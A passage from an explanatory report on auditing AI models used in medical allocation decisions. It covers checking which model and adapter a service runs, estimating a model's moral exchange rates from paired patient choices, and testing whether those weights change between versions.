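| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
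| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts finds more descendants but also produces more false positives, because the test starts to pick up resemblances unrelated to descent. Two medical models trained separately on similar texts can appear related, so a hospital should include other medical models among its controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second. Choosing the prompts on which the known models' outputs differ most reduced the number needed from 3,000 to 500 with no loss of accuracy. The method assumes that the vendor isn't trying to disguise the model's origin.

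### Is the service running the model it advertises?

Asking a model to identify itself is a poor test of which model is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models gave correct technical details about themselves, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from its compressed version's were right about half the time, no better than chance.

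Statistical tests work better if the auditor can run the advertised model independently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of the service's answers among answers the auditor generates from the genuine model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. But honest providers also choose their own temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties, all of which change the text.

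Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for this. They calculate how surprising each returned answer is to the advertised model:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the expected surprise at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. The test then finds the single temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall, and counts the answers that still score above 3. The limit on that count comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, more than 7 out of 200 above that score counts as evidence of substitution.

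An API-TAIL test of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and wrongly flagged each of the 26 ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the requests secretly went to another model, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Substitution with the previous release of the same model was much harder to detect. In one setting, API-TAIL detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests.

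One service that openly adds its own system prompt failed the test 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones, although it advertised the right model. Mei and colleagues treat such services as a special case. A hospital should want the test to flag them, because an unrecorded system prompt could change which patient gets the kidney.

### Why a swapped adapter is hard to notice

The ancestry test works because fine-tuned models stay close to their parents, but for the same reason it reveals little about moral weights. Two adapters for Qwen3-14B could be trained on the same 3,960 kidney cases with different labels, so that one gives a dependent the same weight as 20 years of age and the other gives it the weight of 5 years. Both would learn the same answer format and agree on every easy case. The ancestry test would identify Qwen3-14B as the parent of both, and the hospital would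 still not know which adapter it had. API-TAIL would probably have difficulty detecting a swap too, because it checks for a few odd answers in a normal batch, while a new adapter affects every answer slightly.

Change detection only compares a service with its own past, so the auditor doesn't need the genuine model. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. They average these and compare them with earlier averages. This can reveal a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities.

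Adapters were difficult for every method in the benchmark. After 256 training steps on a small Qwen model, a LoRA had changed the parameters about 250 times less than full fine-tuning had. The problem is probably smaller for the kidney adapter, which Dickerson and colleagues trained at a learning rate 200 times higher. But the benchmark compares an adapted model with its base. A hospital has most reason to worry about one small adapter being swapped for another on the same base, and none of these teams tested that.

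*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that works without log probabilities. It searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model returns a mix of the two tokens on these prompts, but a tiny change in its parameters breaks the tie and it returns only one. With five such prompts and three samples of each, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost roughly $2.20 a year. The team monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

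These methods can't identify what changed, because new hardware, a new system prompt and a new adapter can all trigger the same alarm. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. An alarm is a good reason to measure the exchange rates again. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the rates are unchanged, because an adapter could change nearly tied kidney cases while hardly affecting the model's answer to the prompt "x".

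### Attestation by hardware

If the vendor cooperates, the machine running the model can supply evidence. A trusted execution environment is an isolated, encrypted part of a computer that the operator can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a measurement of the software loaded in the environment before any data is handled there, and an outsider can check that signature against the manufacturer's key. A full check takes about 1.2 seconds, according to *EnclaveX* (2026).

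*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to connect an audit with later use of the model. The vendor loads the model and the auditor loads the test, and neither sees the other's material. The chip signs a statement that a model with this hash got this result on this test. When a doctor later asks a question, a second statement links the answer to the same model. The chip can also certify that a compressed model came from a given original. It could certify the merging of an adapter in the same way, and this would repair the broken chain of hashes. The auditor must check that the signed statement includes the adapter and the system prompt, or the vendor could add either one afterwards.

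Their prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected graphics chip. Newer hardware has removed most of that gap. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200, but 30–40% with poorly chosen software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. The hospital also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine, because these environments mainly protect against attacks by software (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

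### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than trust in the chip. The vendor publishes a commitment, which fixes the parameters without revealing them, and then proves that a computation used exactly those parameters.

A proof of inference shows that the committed model produced a particular answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an established system, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. That delay might be tolerable when allocating a kidney, but not for an agency that decides thousands of benefit claims a day. The paper's own method takes milliseconds but relies on weaker assumptions.

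A proof of training shows that an adapter resulted from a stated procedure on committed data. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves one LoRA training step on one example in 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. The upper figures are for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving one pass through the 3,960 kidney decisions would take about 37 days on a single graphics chip, which is slow but conceivable for an adapter that a hospital replaces once a year.

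In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the vendor commits to the finished model, the auditor then picks the test cases, and the vendor proves the model's score on them. The method doesn't involve the training run. Because the commitment comes first, the vendor can't tune the model to the test. The auditor decides in advance which scores are acceptable. The team estimates 131 seconds of proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model, based on adding up measurements of the main operations.

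None of this makes the moral weights acceptable. The same proof would succeed whether a dependent counted for 5 years or 20, and a perfect proof that the model was trained on a biased committee's decisions would only confirm where the bias came from. Liang and colleagues caution that their certificate does not guarantee a model's safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use.

| Check | Access it needs | Claim it supports |
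|---|---|---|
| Hash | Files on the running machine | These are the recorded files |
| Signed manifest | Files, signature, signer's identity | This party vouched for this combination of files |
| Provenance test | Text output; possible parents and controls | The model descends from this base |
| Substitution test | Text output; the advertised model's parameters | Some answers come from a different model or an unusual setup |
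| Change detection | Repeated queries, sometimes log probabilities | Something has changed since the first check |
| Hardware attestation | Vendor's cooperation, suitable chips | This machine loaded these files, or this model gave this answer |
| Proof of inference | Vendor's cooperation, a commitment | The committed model gave this answer |
| Proof of training | Vendor's cooperation, committed data and base | This procedure and data produced the adapter |
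| Proof of a test score | Vendor's cooperation, a commitment made before the test | The committed model got this score on the auditor's cases |

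## Estimating moral weights from a model's choices

Once an auditor knows which model and adapter are running, the next step is to estimate how many years of age a dependent counts for in the model's choices. No file contains this number, so the auditor has to infer it. The auditor shows the model many pairs of patients, records which patient it picks from each pair, and finds the moral weights that best reproduce those picks. Economists have long used this approach with shoppers and commuters, and they call the result a revealed preference.

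### Building the pairs

Real case files are a poor place to start because their attributes are correlated. If every older patient in the test also has more dependents, a model that favours older patients and a model that favours patients with more dependents will give identical answers. Survey researchers avoid this problem with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles made of several attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the researcher draws each profile's attributes at random from a distribution fixed in advance. If age and number of dependents vary independently across the pairs of profiles, the auditor can separate their effects.

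Random pairs waste many questions, because one patient is often younger and also has more dependents. The informative pairs are close to a tie. Suppose Patient B is 12 years older than Patient A and has one more dependent. A model will tend to pick B if it counts a dependent as worth more than 12 years of age, and A if it counts one as worth less. A hospital that has declared a range of 10 to 15 years per dependent should include age gaps on both sides of each limit, such as 5, 8, 12, 17 and 25 years.

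Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) spread out their test pairs in a similar way in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*. They also added a few pairs in which one option was better on every measure, to check that the model was responding to the numbers at all.

Each pair should appear in both orders and in several wordings, such as "two children who depend on her" and "dependents: 2". Each question should be asked in a new conversation, because earlier answers can influence later ones, and asked several times, because the model's output is partly random. Sixty pairs in two orders and four wordings, with five repeats of each, make 2,400 questions.

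The 2,400 answers provide much less information than 2,400 independent observations would. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, put the same questions to 19 model configurations ten times each. Depending on the question, the median configuration gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of the repeats. They based their main comparisons on averages for each configuration, because ten nearly identical answers should not count as ten pieces of evidence. For a single model, the auditor can use a bootstrap, which means drawing 60 pairs at random from the original 60, allowing the same pair to be drawn more than once, and estimating the exchange rate again. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates gives a reasonable margin of error.

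### The choice model

The standard way to turn choices into moral weights is a logistic model:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), where u = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + γz

Here x₁ is how many decades younger Patient A is than Patient B, and x₂ is how many more dependents A has. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ are the moral weights of youth and dependents. The last term captures the effect of order, with z equal to 1 if the prompt describes A first and −1 if it describes B first. When u is zero, the model picks each patient half the time, and as u grows, the probability of choosing A approaches 1. Each additional attribute adds another term.

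Suppose the fit gives weights of 0.40 per decade younger and 0.20 per extra dependent. One dependent is then worth 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 decades, or five years of age. If A is ten years older than B and has one more dependent, then, ignoring order, u = −0.40 + 0.20 = −0.20, so the model chooses A 45% of the time.

With an order effect of γ = 0.5, the same patient gets the kidney 57% of the time when the prompt describes her first and 33% when it describes her second. An auditor who always put her first would conclude that the model favors her. Moving from second place to first adds 2γ = 1.0 to u, as much as being 25 years younger. Expressing the order effect in years lets an ethics committee see at once whether it matters.

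The size of the coefficients shows how decisive the model is, while their ratio gives the exchange rate. If both were ten times larger, a dependent would still be worth five years, but the model would choose the older patient only 12% of the time. An auditor should therefore report the exchange rate with its margin of error and not compare raw coefficients between models. If the age coefficient is close to zero, the ratio can vary widely between bootstrap samples, and the auditor should report that the test could not measure an exchange rate in years.

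### Order and wording

Boresta and colleagues show that a plausible estimate can be badly misleading. They asked two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, to choose between ways of running an emergency department. Each option specified an average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The models answered as a patient, a physician or an operations manager. The researchers showed every pair of options in both orders, fitted a logistic model with an order term to 24 pairs, and tested it on another 31.

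| Model and role | Picked the first option | Same choice in both orders | Picked the option better on both counts | Outcomes improved prediction beyond order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 87.1% | 26% | 7 of 10 | Unclear |
| 9B, physician | 90.3% | 19% | 9 of 10 | Unclear |
| 9B, operations | 85.5% | 23% | 8 of 10 | Unclear |
| 27B, patient | 82.3% | 35% | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| 27B, physician | 82.3% | 29% | 10 of 10 | Unclear |
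| 27B, operations | 69.4% | 61% | 10 of 10 | Yes |

For the 9B model, the fitted choice model predicted 85.5% to 90.3% of the new choices correctly, but a rule that always predicted the first option did exactly as well. The 9B model chose an option that was worse on both waiting time and opening hours six times, and each time the better option was listed second.

Waiting times and opening hours clearly helped to predict choices in only two of the six cases. In one of these, the 27B model as operations manager, the coefficients imply that cutting the average wait by one minute is worth about 7.5 extra opening hours a week, with a 95% interval from roughly 6 to 17 hours. This interval is based on the assumption that one exchange rate holds for every pair.

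These were small, compressed models with reasoning switched off, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading model would do. The check applies to any model. An auditor should hold back some pairs, use the moral weights to predict the choices on them, and compare those predictions with the predictions of a rule that uses only the order. If the moral weights don't predict better than that rule, the exchange rates are not worth reporting.

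The order of the options matters most where a model's preference is weak. In the kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues swapped the positions of the two patients in 14 pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 36% of the pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. Every change came in a pair where the patients had different numbers of dependents.

In another test, with no earlier answers in the conversation, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health. Both models picked whoever was labelled Patient A. An auditor who tested just one order would have reported that the models put age first, or drinking first, depending only on which patient was labelled A.

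The same appendix also shows that in two of the 14 pairs, GPT-4o chose one patient every time at temperature 1 and the other patient every time at temperature 0. Changing the temperature alone shouldn't reverse a unanimous choice, so something else probably differed between the runs. This is a good reason to save the complete prompt and settings with every answer.

Extra context can also push a choice in an unexpected direction. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that had to save either five young people or six old people. By default it saved the larger group. It saved the young in five of eight runs when the prompt encouraged it to favour them, and in six of eight when the prompt encouraged it to favour the old.

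The example has only eight runs, but it shows why an auditor should test each influence in both directions. A real file might contain a nurse's note that praises one patient. If the auditor only tests notes praising the younger patient, the effect of the praise will look like a higher moral weight on youth.

### When one exchange rate is not enough

The logistic model assumes that enough of one attribute can always make up for another, but some models in the kidney study based every choice on a single attribute. If a model always chooses the younger patient, the fitting software can keep improving the fit by raising the age coefficient, so the coefficient it returns depends mostly on where it stops. The auditor should instead report the priority rule and the range tested. The auditor can still put a limit on the exchange rate. For example, if the model chooses a patient one year younger over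 a patient with four more dependents, each dependent is worth less than three months of age on average.

The software has a similar problem with a model that trades attributes off but almost always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. In that case, the raw choices are more informative than the coefficients. If the model picks the patient with an extra dependent at every age gap up to 4 years and the younger patient at every gap from 6 years, the exchange rate is between 4 and 6 years.

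Moral weights can also depend on each other or on the circumstances, which statisticians call an interaction. Hosseini and colleagues described two patients who were identical except that one had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs. Across all models, 24.2% of answers gave the kidney to the other patient when both had known the risk to their kidneys, compared with 7.5% when neither had known or could easily have found out. A single weight for smoking would average these cases and describe neither accurately. The auditor can fit separate coefficients for each circumstance, or for the first and second dependent, and keep the extra coefficients if they improve predictions on pairs not used in the fit.

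Besides the two patients, Hosseini and colleagues offered the option "decide randomly". The models chose it in 82.6% of trials, while 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the unhealthy habit. The models held the patient with the habit responsible for it, but they agreed more strongly than people did that using it to decide would be unfair (5.6 against 3.9 on a 7-point scale).

This seems to contradict Dickerson and colleagues, who found that models almost never flipped a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the cases. The patients in the earlier study differed in age, dependents and health, which gave the models an accepted reason to prefer one of them. In the newer study, only past behaviour differed, and the doctor expected both patients to do equally well after the transplant. Random choice in the newer study therefore indicates that most of these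 models gave past behaviour little or no moral weight in the allocation.

An auditor who deletes answers that say to decide randomly loses information about the model's preferences. Suppose that out of 100 answers about two patients, only one of whom has a certain habit, 83 say to decide randomly, 15 pick the patient without the habit and 2 pick the other. With the 83 deleted, the model appears to favour the patient without the habit 88% of the time. A better statistical model of the choices gives the random option its own score, so that the probabilities of the three options add up to 1. The report should also give the share of random answers for each kind of pair, and count outright refusals separately, since refusing to answer is different from recommending a random choice.

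It helps to repeat the questions with only the two patients as options. A model that then splits its choices evenly is probably indifferent. If it instead picks the same patient 95% of the time, whichever patient is listed first, it has a preference that did not show when it had another option, and the hospital will see that preference if its software requires the model to name a patient.

The wording of the third option also needs testing. When Hosseini and colleagues checked five of the models, 79.3% of answers chose this option when it read "decide randomly", 73.5% when it read "flip a coin" and 59.1% when it read "decline to choose". Conversation history had a larger effect than switching between the two lottery wordings. Across all 19 configurations, random choice fell from 83% to 64% when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation. A hospital whose doctors enter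 one case at a time should rely on the 64% figure.

### Separating values from beliefs

A model may choose a 32-year-old over a 55-year-old because it gives youth moral weight, or because it predicts that the younger patient will gain more years from the kidney. The choices could be identical, but better medical information would address only wrong predictions. If the moral weights are unapproved, someone needs to correct the model's priorities.

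Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated a model's beliefs from its values in emergency triage. In one case, a 58-year-old former smoker passed red urine once that morning and now feels fine. They asked the model for the probability that he needed emergency care, without mentioning any decision. Separately, they asked the model, which had no memory of the first query, whether he should go to the emergency department, yes or no. The probability is the model's stated belief. The value is how much worse the model treats missing an emergency than sending someone in unnecessarily.

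Let p be the probability of an emergency and r the cost of a missed emergency divided by the cost of an unnecessary referral. If an unnecessary referral costs 1, sending the patient in has an expected cost of 1 − p, and keeping him at home has an expected cost of pr. Referral is cheaper when pr > 1 − p, which is the same as

p > 1/(1 + r)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer anyone with more than a 9% chance of an emergency. If an unnecessary referral is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, the threshold is 91%. Yamin and colleagues worked backwards from each model's decisions and stated probabilities. They fitted a logistic curve to them, found the threshold that best explained the decisions, and calculated r from it. As with exchange rates, this method recovers only how bad the two errors are relative to each other.

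The cases came from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. Physicians wrote the original descriptions, and the researchers varied details such as race, sex and barriers to care. The main comparison with physicians' judgments used 576 variants, of which 64 were clear emergencies. To recover r, Yamin and colleagues could use all 1,248 variants, including those on which the physicians were unsure, because the method compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities and doesn't need a correct answer. This is an advantage for moral questions, which often have no correct answer.

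They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two DeepSeek V4 models, each at three levels of reasoning, for 18 configurations in total. All of them ranked patients well in the main comparison, giving a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency at least 95% of the time. But their default values of r varied widely, from a moderate to a strong preference for safety, and changed with the level of reasoning. A vendor who lowers the reasoning setting to save money may therefore change the moral weights even though the parameters stay the same.

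The researchers then stated a priority in the prompt, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and recovered r again. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely when reasoning was on, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to the stated ratios. The Claude models shifted toward the stated ratios but not far enough, especially at the extremes. A hospital can't assume that a model will apply its declared weights just because they are in the system prompt.

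Most of the models also stated poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 30% likely did not happen 30% of the time. This affects what r means. Suppose a model refers patients whenever it states a probability above 30%, but only 15% of patients at that level have emergencies. Then r is 2.3 when calculated from the stated probability and 5.7 when calculated from the real frequency. The first value describes how the model combines its belief with its decision, and the second describes what happens to patients. An audit should report both if it has enough cases with known outcomes. Yamin and colleagues suggest using locally reviewed cases to choose the threshold that produces the trade-off a hospital wants.

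Another objection is that a model may not act on the probability it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in an earlier study of the method, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using four diagnosis tasks, two of them built from real patient data. Adding random errors that moved the probabilities by about 10% changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. But when the researchers put a probability into the decision prompt, even the model's own earlier estimate, the implied ratios, and therefore the model's apparent values, changed substantially. The models deferred less and made more diagnoses.

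This complicates the obvious way to isolate a moral weight, which is to state the medical facts in each case, as Hosseini and colleagues did when they gave both patients the same prospect of recovery. For kidneys, the alternative would be to ask the model separately how many years each patient would gain, then add the difference to the choice model as another term. If the coefficient for youth fell from 0.40 to 0.05 per decade, most of the apparent preference for youth would be a preference for years gained.

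The test needs cases that break the usual link between age and health, such as a 32-year-old with heart disease and a 55-year-old who is otherwise well. This extends the triage method, which measured the weights given to two errors, not the moral weights of patients' attributes. Given how much stating a probability changed the results, an auditor should run the test both with and without one and be suspicious of an exchange rate that appears in only one version.

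### From invented cases to real files

An exchange rate estimated from two-line vignettes is useful to a hospital only if it predicts the model's recommendations on real files. There is little direct evidence that it does. Real files are far longer than the invented kidney cases, so they contain more details that could affect the model's recommendations.

The closest evidence is in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used kidney waiting-list records from OPTN. For each of 20 donated kidneys, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro a list of 15 candidates who all met the study's criteria for blood type, height and weight. When the records left out those three features, Claude and GPT-4o chose women more often than their share of the list, and Gemini chose men more often. When the records included all the features, the choices were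 closer to the actual proportions. The models didn't need blood type, height and weight to establish basic compatibility, but omitting them changed how the models appeared to treat men and women.

The result also depended on the form of the question. When the medical features were missing, Gemini picked Black candidates as its single top choice less often, but it placed more of them high on the list when it had to rank all 15 candidates. These models are old, and because both tasks used real records, the study can't show how well a vignette would have predicted either result. The findings suggest that a hospital whose software ranks a whole list shouldn't rely on an audit that tested only pairs.

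The product around the model can matter too. ChatGPT Health caught only about 48% of the clear emergencies in the triage cases while unnecessarily referring about 10% of the other patients. Yamin and colleagues found that a different weighting of missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals could explain much, but not all, of this shortfall. Using the stated probabilities of GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, would have caught more emergencies at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. The researchers couldn't find the cause because OpenAI has not disclosed the service's system prompt and the version tested is no longer available. An auditor should run test cases through the product that doctors use, because measurements of the underlying model may not apply to it.

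A hospital can directly test whether weights estimated from vignettes hold for real case files. It can take a few hundred past cases, remove the names, and make copies in which only one attribute differs, such as a patient with two dependents instead of none. Every mention of that attribute has to change, including the line in the social worker's notes about collecting the children from school. The attribute then varies independently of the others, which it doesn't in real files, and the copies keep the originals' length, jargon and irrelevant detail.

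The auditor then uses the exchange rates from the vignettes to predict the product's recommendations on these files. If a dependent is worth 12 years in the vignettes but 4 in the files, the auditor compares the figure from the files with the declared range.

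## Testing whether two versions weigh attributes differently

Suppose the vendor updates the hospital's model. The old version gave a moral weight of 0.40 to each decade of youth and 0.20 to each extra dependent, so an extra dependent counted as much as being five years younger. The auditor repeats the measurement on the new version and gets 0.40 and 0.60, so an extra dependent now counts as much as being fifteen years younger. Some of that gap may be chance, because measuring the old version again would also have given slightly different weights.

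Updates can change moral weights. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) gave 52 models dilemmas about a self-driving car that cannot avoid an accident. They scored each model's preference between passengers and pedestrians, with positive scores favouring pedestrians. The score went from −0.7 to 0.7 between two releases of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, but GPT-4's scores hardly changed over ten months of updates. All these models are now old, but an auditor still can't tell whether a moral weight has changed just from knowing that a model was updated.

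### One choice model for both versions

The auditor gives both versions the same pairs of patients, in the same orders and wordings and with the same settings, then fits one logistic model to all the answers:

u = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + γz + V(δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + δ₃z)

V is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. The terms outside the brackets therefore describe the old version, and δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are the changes in the weight of youth, the weight of dependents and the effect of order. As Allison (1999) explains in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, a model with a δ term for every coefficient is equivalent to fitting each version separately.

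In the example, δ₂ is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. If each version's estimate has a standard error of 0.08, the difference has a standard error of √(0.08² + 0.08²) = 0.113, and z is 0.40/0.113, or about 3.5. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 2,500 tests. For a patient who is ten years older than her rival and has one more dependent, the probability of getting the kidney rises from 45% to 55% from one version to the other.

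This calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, which wastes information. Both versions were tested on the same pairs, and a wording that pushes one toward Patient A probably pushes the other the same way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the differences question by question so that these shared effects cancel. If the errors in the two estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 0.08 and z would rise to 5. A bootstrap gives the same benefit if the auditor resamples pairs of patients and keeps both versions' answers to each pair together. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such paired comparisons.

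The exchange rate needs its own test because it depends on two uncertain weights. *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, by Clark, Leech and colleagues, compared the exchange rates of different groups of people in Britain using the delta method, which approximates the standard error of a ratio from the standard errors of its parts. Suppose the weight of youth also has a standard error of 0.08 and all the errors are independent. The old rate is then 5 years with a standard error of 2.2, and the new one is 15 years with a standard error of 3.6. The difference is 10 years with a standard error of 4.2, so z is 2.4, which is significant at the 5% level but much less decisive than 3.5.

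The auditor should test at the temperature the hospital uses. Miller advises against lowering it to zero to reduce noise, because doing so can bias the result. At temperature zero a model always gives its more likely answer, so a change in an answer's probability from 45% to 55% would look like a complete reversal, while a change from 10% to 40% would not show up.

Auditors can also check their method by testing the old version against itself. Kaplan asked each of 40 model configurations the same questions twice and compared the two sets of answers, so the true difference was zero. The scores for self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. If an auditor's method finds changes in an unchanged model much more often than that, the method is at fault.

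Both versions should run side by side, since Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers. Answers can also change over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time when asked identical moral questions two to four weeks apart, while a GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days. The paper recommends repeating some of the old questions before combining answers from different dates.

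### How many answers the test needs

To compare how often two versions choose the same patient, the auditor needs about this many independent answers from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂. If the probabilities are 45% and 55%, n is about 390. For a change half as large, n would be about four times as large.

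An audit usually tests several attributes. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, an unchanged model has a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test uses the 0.5% level. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and the required n to about 660.

Bonferroni becomes very strict when there are hundreds of candidate differences, such as those produced by an open-ended search. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flagged differences that are false alarms. That is reasonable for a list of leads to investigate. For ten attributes that could each decide who gets a kidney, the stricter Bonferroni rule is worth the extra 270 answers.

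Repeating the test raises the chance of a false alarm, just as adding attributes does. A hospital that tests an unchanged model every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that updates a running statistic as evidence accumulates and triggers an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold to limit false alarms over the whole monitoring period.

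The hospital shouldn't need to run the full test often if it does so only when a cheap change detector raises an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services hourly for over four months and found, for example, about 2.2 likely changes per service per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes.

All these numbers are valid only if the answers are independent. Asking about one pair of patients 390 times can show that the model's answer to that prompt has changed, but not that it weighs dependents differently in general, because the new version may only be reacting to the phrase "two young children". If each pair gets m answers, and answers to the same pair have a correlation of ρ, then n answers in total are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 pairs, 20 answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 400 answers are equivalent to about 38.

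Repeating questions helps up to a point. In an invented example, Miller compares two models on 198 questions. Going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. Infinitely many repeats would reduce it only to about 6.6, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. After the first few repeats, the auditor should write new pairs instead.

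### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Suppose a smaller test finds that the weight of a dependent rose by 0.15, with a standard error of 0.12. The result isn't significant, but the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.39, so the weight could have risen from 0.20 to nearly 0.60. A vendor who wants to report "no significant difference" can do so by running a small enough test.

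Kaplan therefore reports the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The hospital's original standard error was 0.113, so that change is 0.32, or eight years of age per dependent if the weight of youth stays at 0.40. The test would detect a doubling from five years per dependent to ten only about 42% of the time.

To show that a model has stayed within its limits, the auditor needs an equivalence test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) explains the standard method, which is to assume that the difference is too large and test whether the data rule that out. The auditor sets the limits beforehand, taking them from the declared range if the model has declared weights, and runs one test against each limit. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to fall inside the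 limits.

| Measurement | Years per dependent | 90% interval | Against a declared range of 10 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5 | 1.3 to 8.7 | Outside |
| New version | 15 | 9.1 to 20.9 | Unresolved |
| A later version, much larger test | 12.5 | 11.1 to 13.9 | Inside |

The update moved the exchange rate toward the declared range, and the change is statistically significant, but the hospital still can't certify the new version because the test is too small to certify any version. Even if the true rate were exactly 12.5 years, the interval would be about 10.5 years wide, while the declared range spans only 5. The auditor would need about 14 times as many pairs for an 80% chance of passing. Collecting that many would be expensive with human volunteers but is feasible with a model and a template for generating patients.

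Vendors rarely do anything like this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had declared a margin in advance. Singh calculates that showing two versions score within 2 points of each other on MMLU, a common test of knowledge, typically takes 2,164 questions. That is probably too few, because the formula allows for the interval crossing only one limit. When the versions are truly equal, the interval can cross either limit, and allowing for both raises the number to about 3,000.

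A statistically significant difference can also be harmless. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean puzzles and declared an equivalence margin of 10 points. For four models, a paired test found a significant difference between the languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and all four passed the equivalence test. Similarly, a large enough audit could detect a shift from 12 to 12.4 years per dependent, even if the committee had already declared any value from 10 to 15 acceptable.

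### A more decisive model with the same exchange rates

Now suppose the update had doubled both weights, to 0.80 for a decade of youth and 0.40 for a dependent. The sample patient's chance would fall from 45% to 40%. A large enough test would find a significant change in the weight of dependents, although only the model's decisiveness would have changed.

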